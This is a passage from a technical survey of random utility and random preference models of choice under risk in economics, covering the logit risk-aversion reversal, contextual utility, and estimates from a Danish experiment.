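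Experiments normally use many pairs of gambles, each with its own turning point. If a person always chooses the safer gamble, their estimated risk aversion falls somewhere between the lowest and highest turning points, so it depends partly on which pairs the experiment uses.

### Larger stakes lower the ceiling

With CRRA utility, multiplying every payoff by $k$ multiplies the utility gap by $k^{1-r}$. This doesn't change which option anyone prefers, but the factor falls as $r$ rises, which adds to the shrinkage. If the example's payoffs are ten times as large (10, 600 and 50 dollars), the turning point drops from 0.75 to about 0.42. At a hundred times, it is about 0.34. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that as the stakes grow, the turning point converges to the $r$ at which the two options are equally good, here 0.19. At very high stakes, the estimated $r$ of a person who usually takes the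 safe option is therefore barely above that value, however cautious they are.

With CARA utility, adding a fixed sum to every payoff lowers the turning point. Adding 100 dollars to each outcome in the example lowers it from 0.11 to about 0.024.

In a 2015 working paper with the same title, Apesteguia and Ballester computed the CRRA turning points for the gambles that Andersen and colleagues had used, which involved large sums in Danish kroner. Each pair has a riskier gamble and a safer one, with the same chance of the higher payoff in both.

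| Riskier gamble | Safer gamble | Turning point, 10% chance of higher payoff | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,850 or 100 | 2,000 or 1,600 | −1.58 | 0.29 | 1.52 |
| 4,000 or 500 | 2,250 or 1,500 | −1.32 | 0.61 | 2.34 |
| 4,000 or 150 | 2,000 or 1,750 | −1.71 | 0.31 | 1.66 |
| 4,500 or 50 | 2,500 or 1,000 | −0.61 | 0.49 | 1.36 |

A logit model bases its predictions on the gap in expected utility between two options, and that gap can shrink as risk aversion, $r$, rises. In the first row's 10 per cent pair, the safer gamble pays 1,640 kroner on average and the riskier one 475. The gap in expected utility is 1,165 at $r = 0$, 2.4 at $r = 1$ and 0.008 at $r = 2$. At precision 1, a person with $r = 1$ therefore takes the riskier gamble 8 per cent of the time, and a person with $r = 2$ takes it 49.8 per cent of the time. The negative numbers in the 10 per cent column mean that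 the predicted probability of taking the riskier gamble rises with risk aversion for everyone except people who seek risk. For the even-odds pair in the first row, the two gambles are equally good at $r = 0.15$, and the probability of taking the riskier one is already rising again at $r = 0.29$. When Apesteguia and Ballester re-estimated average risk aversion from these data, moving the randomness from the options to people's tastes raised the estimate from 0.66 to 0.75.

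### The unit of money matters, and why

The factor $k^{1-r}$ makes the turning point, and whether the reversal occurs at all, depend on the unit in which payoffs are recorded. No real feature of a person's choices should depend on that unit. Recording the payoffs in cents instead of dollars also multiplies them by 100, so it too lowers the turning point from 0.75 to 0.34. Recording them in units of 5 dollars removes the reversal from the example. The worst payoff is then 0.2 units, which breaks the assumption that payoffs are at least 1, and the gap keeps widening as $r$ grows.

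*Stochastically more risk averse* (Wilcox 2008) had already traced the problem to the scale of utility. In expected utility theory, multiplying a person's utility function by a positive number does not change their preferences, so the size of a utility gap cannot be compared across people. A logit model with a common precision treats these gaps as comparable. Ratios of gaps can be compared, by a theorem that John Pratt published in 1964. For any three payoffs, the utility gain from the worst to the middle one is a larger share of the gain from the worst to the best for the more risk-averse person.

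Wilcox considered mean-preserving spreads over three payoffs, such as a sure 100 pounds against even chances of 50 or 150. The utility gain from 50 to 100 pounds is 57 per cent of the gain from 50 to 150 for a person with $r = 0.5$, and 63 per cent for a person with $r = 0.99$. The percentage is higher for the second person, who is more risk-averse, as the theorem requires. But with the textbook CRRA formula, the utility gap in favour of the sure 100 is only 0.15 for the second person, compared with 0.68 for the first, so at precision 1 the logit probability of choosing it falls from 66 to 54 per cent.

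Rescaling the utility function does not reliably fix this. Wilcox tried five versions of CRRA utility on gambles from an experiment by John Hey, with payoffs of 0, 50, 100 and 150 pounds. Two versions, each of which sets a chosen utility difference to 1, kept people in the right order for a pair of gambles over 0, 50 and 100 pounds. All five failed for the matching pair over 50, 100 and 150 pounds.

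Alternatively, more risk-averse people may have higher precision, by just enough to offset the shrinkage. Hey's data allow a test, because 53 people made 500 choices each, enough for Wilcox to estimate $r$ and precision separately for each person. The two were closely related, with precision about 50 per cent higher for each increase of 0.1 in $r$. We would expect this if everyone had the same precision when money is measured in units of about 69 pounds. The unit had to be at least about 60 pounds to put people in the right order on all sixteen mean-preserving pairs in the experiment, so the relationship was just strong enough.

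The reversal comes back with different gambles. On payoffs of 100, 150 and 200 pounds, even the top of Wilcox's 90 per cent confidence interval, a unit of about 80 pounds, is too small to prevent it. Any fixed unit is too small once the worst payoff is large enough. I read the relationship in Hey's data more as an adjustment for the model's scale than as a fact about cautious people, since it is hard to see why a psychological link between caution and consistency would take exactly this form.

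Wilcox's result covers logit and similar models when the gambles have three possible payoffs and one is a mean-preserving spread of the other. Apesteguia and Ballester's later proof extends it to every pair of gambles that can be ordered by risk aversion, but assumes CRRA or CARA utility.

### Choices against a sure amount

Blavatskyy (2011), in *Probabilistic risk aversion with an arbitrary outcome set*, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming any particular utility function, or even that the outcomes are sums of money. The paper shows that additive-noise models cannot rank people by risk aversion at all. It uses a natural definition, under which Anne is more risk-averse than Bob if she is at least as likely as he is to choose any sure outcome over any gamble, and strictly more likely in at least one case.

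For a logit model the argument takes a few lines. A sure outcome counts as a gamble with only one possible result, so the definition also covers choices between two sure amounts. Anne must be at least as likely as Bob to take 10 dollars over 11, and at least as likely to take 11 over 10. The two probabilities add up to 1 for each person, so Anne and Bob must choose between sure amounts with identical frequencies. In a logit model, identical frequencies mean identical utility gaps once we multiply by precision:

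$$\mu_A\,[u_A(x) - u_A(y)] = \mu_B\,[u_B(x) - u_B(y)] \quad \text{for all sure } x, y$$

Expected utilities are averages of these same utilities, so Anne and Bob also have the same expected-utility gap between any two gambles. They therefore make every choice with the same probability, and neither can be more risk-averse than the other.

Even if choices between two sure amounts have no place in a definition of risk aversion, dropping them doesn't fix the usual models, because the reversals in the long-shot example remain. In those models, risk aversion also changes how often people pick the smaller of two sure amounts, although there is no risk to avoid. At precision 1, the chance of taking 10 dollars over 11 rises from 27 per cent at $r = 0$ to 48 per cent at $r = 1$ and 49.8 per cent at $r = 2$.

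Blavatskyy explains the result differently in *Stronger Utility* (2011). In an additive-noise model, we can replace any gamble with its certainty equivalent without changing any choice probabilities, and this substitution loses information about attitudes to risk. The definition of "more risk-averse" does work in a model where people choose what they prefer except for a fixed chance of a mistake, because the size of the utility gap then doesn't affect choice probabilities.

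### Risk aversion in games

The reversal also affects game theory, where many researchers describe imperfect play with a quantal response equilibrium, introduced by Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey in 1995. In its usual form, each player chooses among actions by the logit formula, given the other players' choice probabilities, and in equilibrium everyone's probabilities are mutually consistent. An action whose payoff depends on what an opponent does is a gamble, with the opponent's probabilities as the odds. If the formula uses expected utility, then for given odds, once risk aversion passes a certain level, more risk-averse players are more likely to choose the riskier action.

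Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, noticed that curved utility functions change the scale of the errors, and corrected for this by rescaling utility so that the worst payoff in the game has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. In one of their games, a player has a safe action that pays 160 or 200 and a risky one that pays 10 or 370, depending on the opponent's move, so 10 has utility 0 and 370 has utility 1. The table compares the model with and without rescaling for an opponent who is equally likely to make either move. The precisions in the two columns are not comparable, because rescaling makes the utility gaps 360 times smaller at $r = 0$ but about ten times larger at $r = 2$.

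| Risk aversion $r$ | Chance of the risky action, textbook CRRA, precision 1 | Chance of the risky action, rescaled utility, precision 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | over 99% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 20% |
| 1 | 25% | 5% |
| 2 | 49% | 1% |

Rescaling utility let Goeree and colleagues prove that greater risk aversion makes this player choose the risky action less often in equilibrium, after allowing for the opponent's reaction. The rescaled model also fitted their data, in which players in this position chose the risky action 35 per cent of the time. Any quantal response equilibrium with risk-neutral players predicts 50 per cent or more. Their estimates of $r$ from three sets of games were similar, at 0.42, 0.44 and 0.43.

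The correction works here because the risky action is the one that can pay 10. Suppose the same game had two more actions, one paying a sure 100 and the other paying 20 or 200 with equal chances. Neither can pay as little as 10, so both rescaled utilities approach 1 as risk aversion grows, and the gap between them closes. Choosing between these two actions at precision 10, a player with $r = 2$ would take the riskier one 14 per cent of the time, and a player with $r = 5$ would take it 42 per cent of the time.

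## What if the randomness lies in people's preferences instead?

A random preference model, also called a random parameter model, puts the randomness in a person's taste for risk rather than in the values of the gambles. For each choice, the person draws a level of risk aversion from a distribution, uses that same level to value every option, and picks the best one. The draw may reflect one person being bolder on some days than on others, or it may represent which member of a population with stable but varied tastes happens to be choosing. The formula for a single choice is the same under both interpretations, as it was for the commuter's error term.

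### The long shot again

Take again the choice between a sure 5 dollars and the one-in-ten shot at 60, which people prefer only if their risk aversion is below about 0.19. If a person's typical risk aversion is $r$ and today's draw is $r + \varepsilon$, the person gambles whenever $r + \varepsilon$ is below 0.19. With logistic noise, Apesteguia and Ballester show that this gives

$$P(\text{riskier}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\lambda\,(r^* - r)\right)}$$

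where $r^*$ is the risk aversion at which the two options are equally good, here 0.19. The formula looks like a logit, but the exponent contains a gap in risk aversion instead of a gap in utility. The precision $\lambda$ measures how tightly the draws bunch around $r$, so we cannot compare it with the logit precision $\mu$.

| Typical risk aversion $r$ | Chance of the long shot, logit on expected utility, $\mu = 1$ | Chance of the long shot, random preferences, $\lambda = 3$ |
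|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 64% |
| 0.19 | 49% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 28% |
| 0.75 | 22% | 16% |
| 1 | 23% | 8% |
| 2 | 33% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 39% | 0.02% |

The right-hand column falls all the way down because raising $r$ shifts every possible draw upwards. Draws that already favoured the 5 dollars still do, and some that favoured the gamble now favour the 5 dollars, so the set of draws that lead to gambling can only shrink. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that this holds for any noise distribution and any pair of options that the taste parameter puts in order, including payments at different dates ordered by impatience. Only the sign of the utility gap matters for each draw, so the result holds even though the gap shrinks towards zero for very cautious people.

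Random preferences remove several of the logit's other problems. A group that takes the long shot one time in three now has a single estimate of risk aversion, 0.42, where the logit had two. If a group never takes it, the estimate rises without limit, which is reasonable because the group has shown only that its risk aversion is high. Recording the payoffs in cents leaves $r^*$ at 0.19, since CRRA preferences between gambles do not depend on the unit. Near-copies also stop being a problem. If people can choose a sure 30 dollars, the gamble on 16 or 64, or a copy of that gamble with an extra cent, each person values both gambles with the same draw of risk aversion. The copy therefore attracts only people who would have gambled anyway, apart from the few whose draw is very close to the threshold.

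### Reading tastes off choice shares

The logistic curve is convenient but not necessary if the analyst offers the right choices. The first task in the Danish experiment pairs a gamble paying 3,850 or 100 kroner with one paying 2,000 or 1,600. When the higher payoff in each gamble has a 50 per cent chance, a person with $r = 0.15$ is indifferent between them. At 60 per cent the threshold is 0.41, and at 70 per cent it is 0.68. If 20, 35 and 50 per cent of a group take the riskier gamble in these three pairs, then 20 per cent have a risk aversion below 0.15, 15 per cent are between 0.15 and 0.41, 15 per cent are between 0.41 and 0.68, and half are above 0.68. The analyst can add pairs to get more detail in any part of the distribution.

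The data would also refute the model if the share taking the riskier gamble fell from 35 to 30 per cent when its chance of the higher payoff rose from 60 to 70 per cent, because no distribution of tastes could explain that fall. *Random utility models with ordered types and domains* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2020) proves that choices fit the model if and only if they avoid such inconsistencies across menus and people never choose an option that is best for nobody. The result covers most menus that experimenters use, including those with more than two gambles, as long as the options on each menu can be ordered from riskier to safer. Outside the laboratory, Cohen and Einav (2007) used the same ordering to estimate risk aversion from drivers' choices of insurance deductible.

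### The independence axiom, for one draw and for a crowd

A CRRA parameter describes a person's taste narrowly. Gul and Pesendorfer's *Random expected utility* (2006) models a person as drawing a whole utility function and then maximising expected utility with it. The model's main condition is a random-choice version of the independence axiom of expected utility theory.

Suppose someone prefers the gamble on $16 or $64 to a sure $30. Now suppose the option they choose is played only if a ten-sided die lands on one particular face, and otherwise they get nothing. Their choice matters only on that face, where it is the same as the original choice, so they should still prefer the gamble. The independence axiom generalizes this: if someone prefers gamble A to gamble B, then mixing each with the same third gamble C, in the same proportion, must not change the preference.

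Gul and Pesendorfer's condition, which they call linearity, applies the same idea to the frequency of choices:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = P\big(\alpha A + (1-\alpha)C \ \text{ over } \ \alpha B + (1-\alpha)C\big)$$

Under random preferences, if 74 per cent of choices go to the gamble, 74 per cent must still go to it when the die decides whether anything is paid, because every preference drawn obeys independence. This property is called linearity. With additive noise and a precision of 1, as we saw, the share drops to 53 per cent. Gul and Pesendorfer proved that choice frequencies come from some distribution of utility functions exactly when they satisfy linearity and three milder conditions: adding an option never makes an existing one more popular, choice frequencies vary continuously as gambles are blended, and nobody chooses an option that is a blend of others on the menu.

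Additive noise gives every gamble and every blend of gambles its own draw, so the ranking behind a choice violates independence with probability one. Echenique and Tserenjigmid, drawing on the comparison of the two models in a book chapter by Strzalecki (2025), *Risk*, conclude that random expected utility is the better way to make expected utility random. Their example is a choice between a sure 10 dollars and a 90 per cent chance of 30. If the same noise is added to the utility of each prize instead of to the gambles, nobody takes the 10 dollars, however far both chances shrink. The argument is weaker if the noise comes from inattention rather than preferences.

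### Can choices reveal the whole distribution of tastes?

For options in general, choice shares cannot identify how preferences are distributed in a population. Suppose half of a population ranks four options as a, b, c, d and the other half ranks them b, a, d, c. In a second population, half rank them a, b, d, c and half rank them b, a, c, d. The two populations produce the same choice shares from every possible menu. They differ only in whether the people who prefer a to b also prefer c to d, which the shares from separate menus cannot show. Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, traces this kind of example to Peter Fishburn.

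Gul and Pesendorfer showed that when people choose among gambles by expected utility, choice shares do determine the distribution of preferences. Lin gives a short proof, and its idea can be shown with prizes of 0, 50 and 100 dollars. Expected utility lets us set the utility of 0 at 0 and that of 100 at 1, which leaves one unknown per person, the utility of 50. If people choose between a sure 50 dollars and a 60 per cent chance of 100, those who take the 50 have a utility for it above 0.6. Repeating this with every chance from 0 to 100 per cent gives the whole distribution of that utility.

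A fourth prize, say 20 dollars, adds a second unknown utility, and the analyst now needs the joint distribution of the two. The share of people who choose an even chance of 20 or 50 over a 40 per cent chance of 100 is the share whose utilities for 20 and 50 average more than 0.4. Other gambles reveal the distribution of any other weighted sum of the two utilities. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, the distributions of all weighted sums determine the joint distribution, much as a full set of shadows determines the shape of an object. The Fishburn problem doesn't arise, because a single question can mix several prizes.

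This result applies to ideal data, with unlimited choices from unlimited menus. An experiment with forty pairs of gambles identifies only some points on the distribution of preferences, so researchers have to assume the rest.

### What changed in the Danish data

Apesteguia and Ballester fitted both kinds of model to the 7,928 choices made by the 253 Danish adults, using CRRA utility in both. The additive-noise model was a logit on expected utility. The random preference model used logistic noise on $r$, as in the formula above.

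| Group | Estimated $r$, additive noise | Estimated $r$, random preferences | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 subjects | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Most risk-averse half | 1.03 | 1.23 | 0.15 to 0.26 |
| Most risk-averse fifth | 1.46 | 1.87 | 0.23 to 0.61 |

They ranked people from most to least cautious by how often each had taken the riskier gamble, so the ranking did not depend on either model. The gap between the two models' estimates widens with risk aversion, as expected if the logit's ceiling is holding its estimates down. The difference in money is small for the whole sample. Someone with $r = 0.66$ values even chances of 16 or 64 dollars at about 34.70 dollars, and someone with $r = 0.75$ at about 34. For the most cautious fifth, the two values are 28.70 and 26.30.

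In the random preference model, the precision estimate $\lambda$ stays between 2.5 and 2.9 for every group. In the logit, the precision estimate $\mu$ climbs from 0.28 for the whole sample to 129 for the most cautious fifth, with a very large standard error. As expected, the logit fits very cautious people by estimating that their choices are unusually consistent. When Apesteguia and Ballester held each model's precision at its whole-sample value, the logit estimated the risk aversion of the most cautious fifth at 0.71, barely above the average, while the random preference model estimated it at 1.92.

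Nobody knows these people's true risk aversion, so a higher estimate is not by itself a better one. *Random Discounted Expected Utility* (Apesteguia, Ballester and Gutiérrez-Daza, 2024) gives some independent support for the random preference model. It extended the model so that each person draws a discount rate as well as a risk-aversion parameter, and applied it to the same Danish experiment. The extended model fitted better overall than the additive-noise models, including versions with a correction proposed by Wilcox. A cruder measure of a person's tastes is the point in a list of choices where they switch from one column to the other. The random preference estimates agreed closely with these switching points, while the additive-noise estimates were only weakly related to them and took implausible values for some people.

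Drawing risk aversion and the discount rate together makes choice probabilities harder to compute, which is one reason economists have been slow to adopt such models. Both tastes also affect choices between money now and money later. Someone who gains little from extra money may take 71.50 dollars today over 80 dollars in a year, even if they discount the future less than a risk-neutral person who waits. Apesteguia and colleagues avoid the computing problem by fixing the risk-aversion draw, finding the discount rate at which the person would switch, and averaging over the risk-aversion draws.

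### Choices the model rules out

Every draw in a random preference model respects stochastic dominance, so the model gives the choice of a dominated gamble a probability of exactly zero. This is an improvement on a logit that has people choose 10 dollars over 11 more than a quarter of the time, but it is too strict, since experimenters do see a few dominated choices. It also makes estimation awkward, because a single dominated choice gives the entire data set probability zero, whatever the value of $r$. For example, the last pair in each Danish task offered two sure amounts, such as 2,000 or 3,850 kroner, and one subject picking the 2,000, perhaps by ticking the wrong box, would be enough to cause this.

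The model has a related problem with mean-preserving spreads. Everyone with $r$ above 0 prefers a sure 40 dollars to equal chances of 0 or 80, and also to equal chances of 39 or 41. If every draw of $r$ is above 0, the model predicts that nobody ever takes either gamble. Logistic noise allows some negative draws. At the whole-sample Danish estimates, about 13 per cent of draws fall below 0, so the model predicts that about 13 per cent of choices go to the gamble on 0 or 80 and the same share to the gamble on 39 or 41. People seem unlikely to treat a swing of 40 dollars and a swing of one dollar alike.

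The usual repair is a slip, or tremble. With a small probability $\kappa$ the person ends up with the option they did not want:

$$P_{\text{observed}} = (1-\kappa)\,P + \kappa\,(1-P)$$

As long as $\kappa$ is below one half, the chance of taking the riskier gamble still falls with risk aversion. The two sides of the linearity condition also still match for pairs of gambles, because the same slip rate applies to both. Apesteguia and Ballester estimated $\kappa$ at 5 per cent in the Danish data, along with the numbers in the table above, and found 3 per cent when they allowed slips in the logit too. A constant slip rate is crude, though, because it makes people as likely to take 10 dollars over 1,000 as over 11, and it leaves the shares for large and small spreads identical.

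### Mixed logit

A mixed logit uses both kinds of randomness. Each person has a risk aversion drawn from a distribution with density $f$, and on top of that each option gets a fresh Gumbel error at every choice. For one choice, the probability is an ordinary logit averaged over the possible tastes:

$$P(i) = \int \frac{\exp\left(\mu V_i(r)\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(\mu V_j(r)\right)}\, f(r)\, dr$$

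If $f$ puts all its weight on one value, this is the plain logit. As $\mu$ grows without limit, the Gumbel errors stop affecting choices and the model becomes the random preference model. Between these extremes, it can describe people who differ from one another and are each somewhat inconsistent. To separate differences between people from inconsistency within each person, the analyst needs several choices from each person. Because a person's $r$ stays the same throughout, the analyst multiplies that person's logit probabilities together before averaging over $r$. Nearly always choosing the safer option is then evidence of caution, and switching back and forth is evidence of a low $\mu$.

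Because each person in a mixed logit values similar gambles with the same $r$, the model reduces the red bus problem for the group as a whole. It does not remove the risk-aversion reversal, since each person still chooses by a logit on expected utility. If half of a group has $r = 0.5$ and half has $r = 0.75$, the group chooses the long shot over 5 dollars 23 per cent of the time at $\mu = 1$. Raising the second half's $r$ to 3 makes the group more cautious, yet that share rises to 32 per cent. An analyst who uses a mixed logit to allow for varied tastes still has to consider the scale of utility.

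### Tastes that break the independence axiom

Random expected utility assumes that every preference drawn obeys independence. If some people's preferences violate it, the analyst would want to draw from a wider class, but choices may then not reveal which preferences people have. Lin studies whether they do for several classes.

One is disappointment aversion, which Faruk Gul proposed in 1991. A person compares each outcome with the value of the gamble as a whole, and outcomes below that value weigh more heavily. The value $v$ solves

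$$v = \sum_x p(x)\,\phi(x,v), \qquad \phi(x,v) = \begin{cases} u(x) & \text{if } u(x) \le v \\[4pt] \dfrac{u(x)+\beta v}{1+\beta} & \text{if } u(x) > v \end{cases}$$

This amounts to a weighted average in which each disappointing outcome counts $1+\beta$ times. At $\beta = 0$ it is expected utility. With utility $2\sqrt{x}$ and $\beta = 1$, the gamble on 16 or 64 dollars has a value of $(16 + 2 \times 8)/3 = 10.67$, equivalent to a sure 28.44 dollars instead of the 36 under expected utility. The person therefore prefers a sure 30 dollars, which has a value of 10.95. If each option has only a one-in-ten chance of being played, the 16-dollar outcome is no longer a disappointment, since the person will most likely get nothing. The gamble then has a value of 0.63 and the 30 dollars a value of 0.58, so the person prefers the gamble. This switch violates the independence axiom without any noise.

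Lin proves that choice shares still determine the full joint distribution of utility functions and $\beta$. The proof uses only gambles on the best and second-best prizes. Such a gamble's value lies between the values of those two prizes, so every prize except the best is a disappointment, and trade-offs among the lower prizes depend only on $u$. $\beta$ affects only trade-offs that involve the best prize, and its effect depends on how likely that prize is. The analyst can therefore separate $\beta$ from $u$ by varying the probability of the best prize, using the distributions of weighted sums as before.

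Weighted expected utility, which Chew Soo Hong proposed in 1983, gives every prize a weight $w(x)$ as well as a utility:

$$V = \frac{\sum_x u(x)\,w(x)\,p(x)}{\sum_x w(x)\,p(x)}$$

Lin finds that choice shares determine the distribution here when there are three prizes, but not when there are four or more. For the latter case, Lin constructs two different distributions of utilities and weights that produce identical choices from every menu. In the still broader class of betweenness preferences, which require only that a blend of two equally good gambles be as good as either, choice shares may not determine the distribution even with three prizes. Lin's example swaps the lower parts of two people's preferences, as in the Fishburn example.

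Lin doubts that the failures come from having too many unknowns. With four prizes, weighted expected utility has four per person and disappointment aversion has three, yet recovery succeeds in another model, for choices without known odds, that has infinitely many. The failures apply to data that record only the choice shares from each menu separately. In Lin's three-prize example, people in one population never make a particular pair of choices, while those in the other make it half the time. An experiment that follows the same people across menus could therefore tell the two populations apart, provided that their tastes don't change between questions. Rank-dependent utility, in which an outcome's weight depends on how it ranks among the possible outcomes, lies outside the betweenness class except where it reduces to expected utility, so Lin's theorems leave its case open.

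## Can a more flexible error term solve the problem?

Random preferences avoid risk-aversion reversals by using only the sign of each utility gap, not its size. As a result, a $1 swing can deter people as much as a $40 swing. Economists who want choice probabilities to reflect how strongly people prefer an option have kept the additive error and looked for a better way to scale it. They disagree about whether any scale is good enough.

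### Dividing by the range of utilities

Wilcox proposed a model called contextual utility. It divides the gap in expected utility by the difference in utility between the best and worst payoffs in the pair:

$$P(S \text{ over } R) = F\left(\mu\,\frac{EU(S) - EU(R)}{u(z_{\max}) - u(z_{\min})}\right)$$

Here $F$ is the logistic function from the ordinary logit. The idea behind contextual utility comes from hearing experiments, in which listeners confuse tones more often when the tones span a wider range. Contextual utility gives every pair of gambles its own scale, whereas Goeree and colleagues rescaled utility once for a whole game.

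In the choice between a sure 5 dollars and the one-in-ten chance of 60 dollars, the best payoff is 60 dollars and the worst is 1 dollar. If we set their utilities to 1 and 0, the gamble has a utility of 0.1 for everybody. Raising $r$ changes only the utility of the 5 dollars, which rises from 0.07 at $r = 0$ to 0.39 at $r = 1$ and 0.96 at $r = 3$. At a precision of 10, the probability of choosing the gamble falls from 58 per cent to 5 per cent and 0.02 per cent.

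Wilcox proved that this works for any mean-preserving spread over three payoffs, as long as the more risk-averse person is at least as precise as the other. With CRRA utility, the unit of money also no longer matters, since multiplying every payoff by ten changes the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor.

The guarantee does not extend beyond three payoffs, as Apesteguia and Ballester pointed out. Suppose that two gambles each pay 1 dollar one time in ten. Otherwise the safer gamble pays 40 dollars, and the riskier one pays 16 or 64 dollars with equal probability. Every risk-averse person prefers the safer gamble. At precision 10, contextual utility gives it a 62 per cent chance of being chosen at $r = 0.75$, but only 53 per cent at $r = 2$ and 50 per cent at $r = 3$. For a very risk-averse person, the step from 1 dollar to 16 accounts for nearly all of the utility range, so dividing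 by that range makes the differences in utility between 16, 40 and 64 dollars almost vanish.

Contextual utility also does little to fix the model's predictions when the odds shrink. At precision 10, the person with $r = 0.5$ takes the gamble on 16 or 64 dollars over a sure 30 dollars 79 per cent of the time. This falls to 52 per cent if each option has only a one-in-ten chance of being played.

The best support for contextual utility comes from a prediction test. John Hey and Chris Orme had asked 80 people to choose between gambles built from four sets of three prizes, with the same probabilities used for each set. Wilcox fitted several models to choices over two of the sets (0, 10 and 20 pounds, and 0, 10 and 30 pounds) and used them to predict choices over a third (10, 20 and 30 pounds). The test was hard because people took the safer gamble 76 per cent of the time in the first two sets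 and only 38 per cent of the time in the third. Contextual utility predicted significantly better than the ordinary logit, a logit on the logarithm of value, and a random preference model. Among the models that did reasonably well, the choice of error term affected the quality of the predictions about five times as much as the choice between expected utility and rank-dependent utility. When Wilcox fitted the models to all three sets together, contextual utility was only slightly ahead of the ordinary logit and random preferences.

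### Putting the error on certainty equivalents

Another way to escape the arbitrary scale of utility is to measure value in money. The analyst works out each gamble's certainty equivalent and adds the error to that:

$$P(S \text{ over } R) = F\left(\mu\,[CE(S) - CE(R)]\right)$$

When one option is a sure amount, this makes people with a higher $r$ less likely to choose the gamble, because a gamble's certainty equivalent always falls as $r$ rises. At a precision of 1 per dollar, the chance of choosing the long shot over a sure 5 dollars falls from 87 per cent at $r = 0$ to 10 per cent at $r = 0.5$ and 2 per cent at $r = 3$.

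Choices between two gambles are harder. Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, give an example from the Danish experiment, which offered a choice between even chances of 4,500 or 50 kroner and even chances of 2,500 or 1,000. With CRRA utility, the safer gamble's certainty equivalent is 525 kroner below the riskier one's at $r = 0$, 1,344 kroner above it at $r = 1.67$, and only 1,122 above it at $r = 5$. The gap shrinks because at $r = 1.67$ the riskier gamble is already worth only 131 kroner and can't fall below 50, while the safer gamble is still worth 1,475 and can fall to 1,000. The model therefore predicts that people with $r = 5$ take the riskier gamble more often than people with $r = 1.67$. The same reversal occurs at some level of risk aversion in 36 of the 40 pairs in the experiment, and the other four are choices between two sure amounts.

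### Estimating precision along with risk aversion

A simpler defence keeps the ordinary logit and estimates $\mu$ together with $r$. Keffert and Schweizer trace this argument to a 2018 survey by Levon Barseghyan and colleagues, who argued that reversals are most worrying when an analyst imposes one precision on people with different levels of risk aversion, and less worrying when precision can adjust.

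Conte and Hey (2018), in *Rehabilitating the Random Utility Model*, went further and declared the logit safe to use. They point out that an analyst can infer from a single choice only whether $r$ lies above or below the level at which the two options are equally good. Two values of $r$ can fit the same data for one pair of options at a known precision, but experiments use many pairs.

They add a second pair to the long-shot example, in which the chance of winning 60 dollars is 0.3 instead of 0.1. People are indifferent at $r = 0.80$ in this pair and at $r = 0.19$ in the original. Someone who takes the 5 dollars in the original pair and the gamble in the new one should have an $r$ between these two values, and the logit's estimate falls there. For someone who takes the 5 dollars both times, the estimate is about 1.5 if the analyst fixes precision at 1.5. If the analyst estimates precision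 too, the precision estimate grows without limit, and in the limit every $r$ above 0.80 fits perfectly. Estimated risk aversion then has no ceiling, but the analyst can't estimate how far above 0.80 this person's $r$ is.

Conte and Hey also simulated choices in the Danish tasks. They generated 1,000 data sets from a logit and 1,000 from a random preference model, using the parameter values that Apesteguia and Ballester had estimated for the whole sample. They then fitted both models to each data set.

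| Model that generated the choices | True $r$ | Average $r$ from the fitted logit | Average $r$ from the fitted random preference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit on expected utility | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.696 |
| Random preferences | 0.752 | 0.676 | 0.752 |

Each model recovers the true parameters when it generated the data, but not otherwise. The logit can therefore recover its own parameters despite the reversals. But each simulation gave everybody the same moderate $r$, and the logit's problems arise with very cautious people and with comparisons between people. The simulations test neither, so they don't show that the logit is safe.

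Conte and Hey also argue that the shrinking utility gap is a feature of CRRA preferences, which the logit captures and the random preference model misses. This is hard to accept, because the size of a utility gap depends on the scale the analyst picks for utility, not on anybody's preferences.

Conte and Hey's later paper, *REDRUM* (2026), is more careful about the conditions. Multiplying every payoff by $k$ multiplies each utility gap by $k^{1-r}$, and dividing the precision by the same factor cancels this exactly. For any given $r$, the model then fits the data equally well whatever the unit of money. Estimating both parameters therefore gives the same $r$ whether payoffs are in dollars or cents, which removes one of the odder results of fixing the precision.

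The cancellation fails when one data set mixes different scales. Suppose half the tasks involve payoffs a hundred times larger than the rest. The utility gaps in the large tasks are then ten times wider for a person with $r = 0.5$ but a hundred times narrower for a person with $r = 2$. No single precision can offset this in both halves of the data, so the estimate of $r$ reflects differences in consistency as well as attitudes to risk. In Conte and Hey's simulations, imposing a common error scale on such data could distort the estimates, and letting the error variance differ between groups of tasks made them stable again.

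### Must a more cautious person prefer the safer gamble more strongly?

Keffert and Schweizer share the concern about the ordinary logit but think its critics ask for too much. The critics want a more risk-averse person to choose the safer gamble more often whenever the other gamble is a mean-preserving spread of it. That assumes the preference for the safer gamble gets stronger as risk aversion rises, and Keffert and Schweizer show that it need not.

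They measure the strength of a preference in money. Take the gamble that a person likes less, $X$, and ask how much we would have to add to each of its payoffs to make it as good as the other gamble, $Y$. This premium $\pi$ solves

$$E[u(X + \pi)] = E[u(Y)]$$

If the person prefers $X$ instead, the premium is minus the amount that we would have to add to $Y$.

The two gambles discussed earlier each pay 1 dollar one time in ten. Otherwise, the first pays 40 dollars and the second pays 16 or 64 dollars on a coin toss. A person with $r = 0.5$ would need an extra 2.50 dollars on every payoff of the second gamble to accept it over the first. This premium peaks at about 2.80 dollars near $r = 0.75$, then drops to 14 cents at $r = 2$ and less than a cent at $r = 3$. Very cautious people care almost only about the 1-dollar outcome, which is equally likely in both gambles, so a tiny increase in that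 payoff makes up for the coin toss. By this measure, a model in which these people choose almost at random may describe them correctly. Two 1981 papers on choice with background risk, one by Richard Kihlstrom, David Romer and Steve Williams and the other by Stephen Ross, had already found the same pattern.

In the choice between the long shot and 5 dollars, by contrast, a person with $r = 3$ would need an extra 3.74 dollars on every payoff to accept the long shot, and this premium keeps rising with $r$. Near-indifference therefore cannot justify the logit's prediction that this person gambles 39 per cent of the time.

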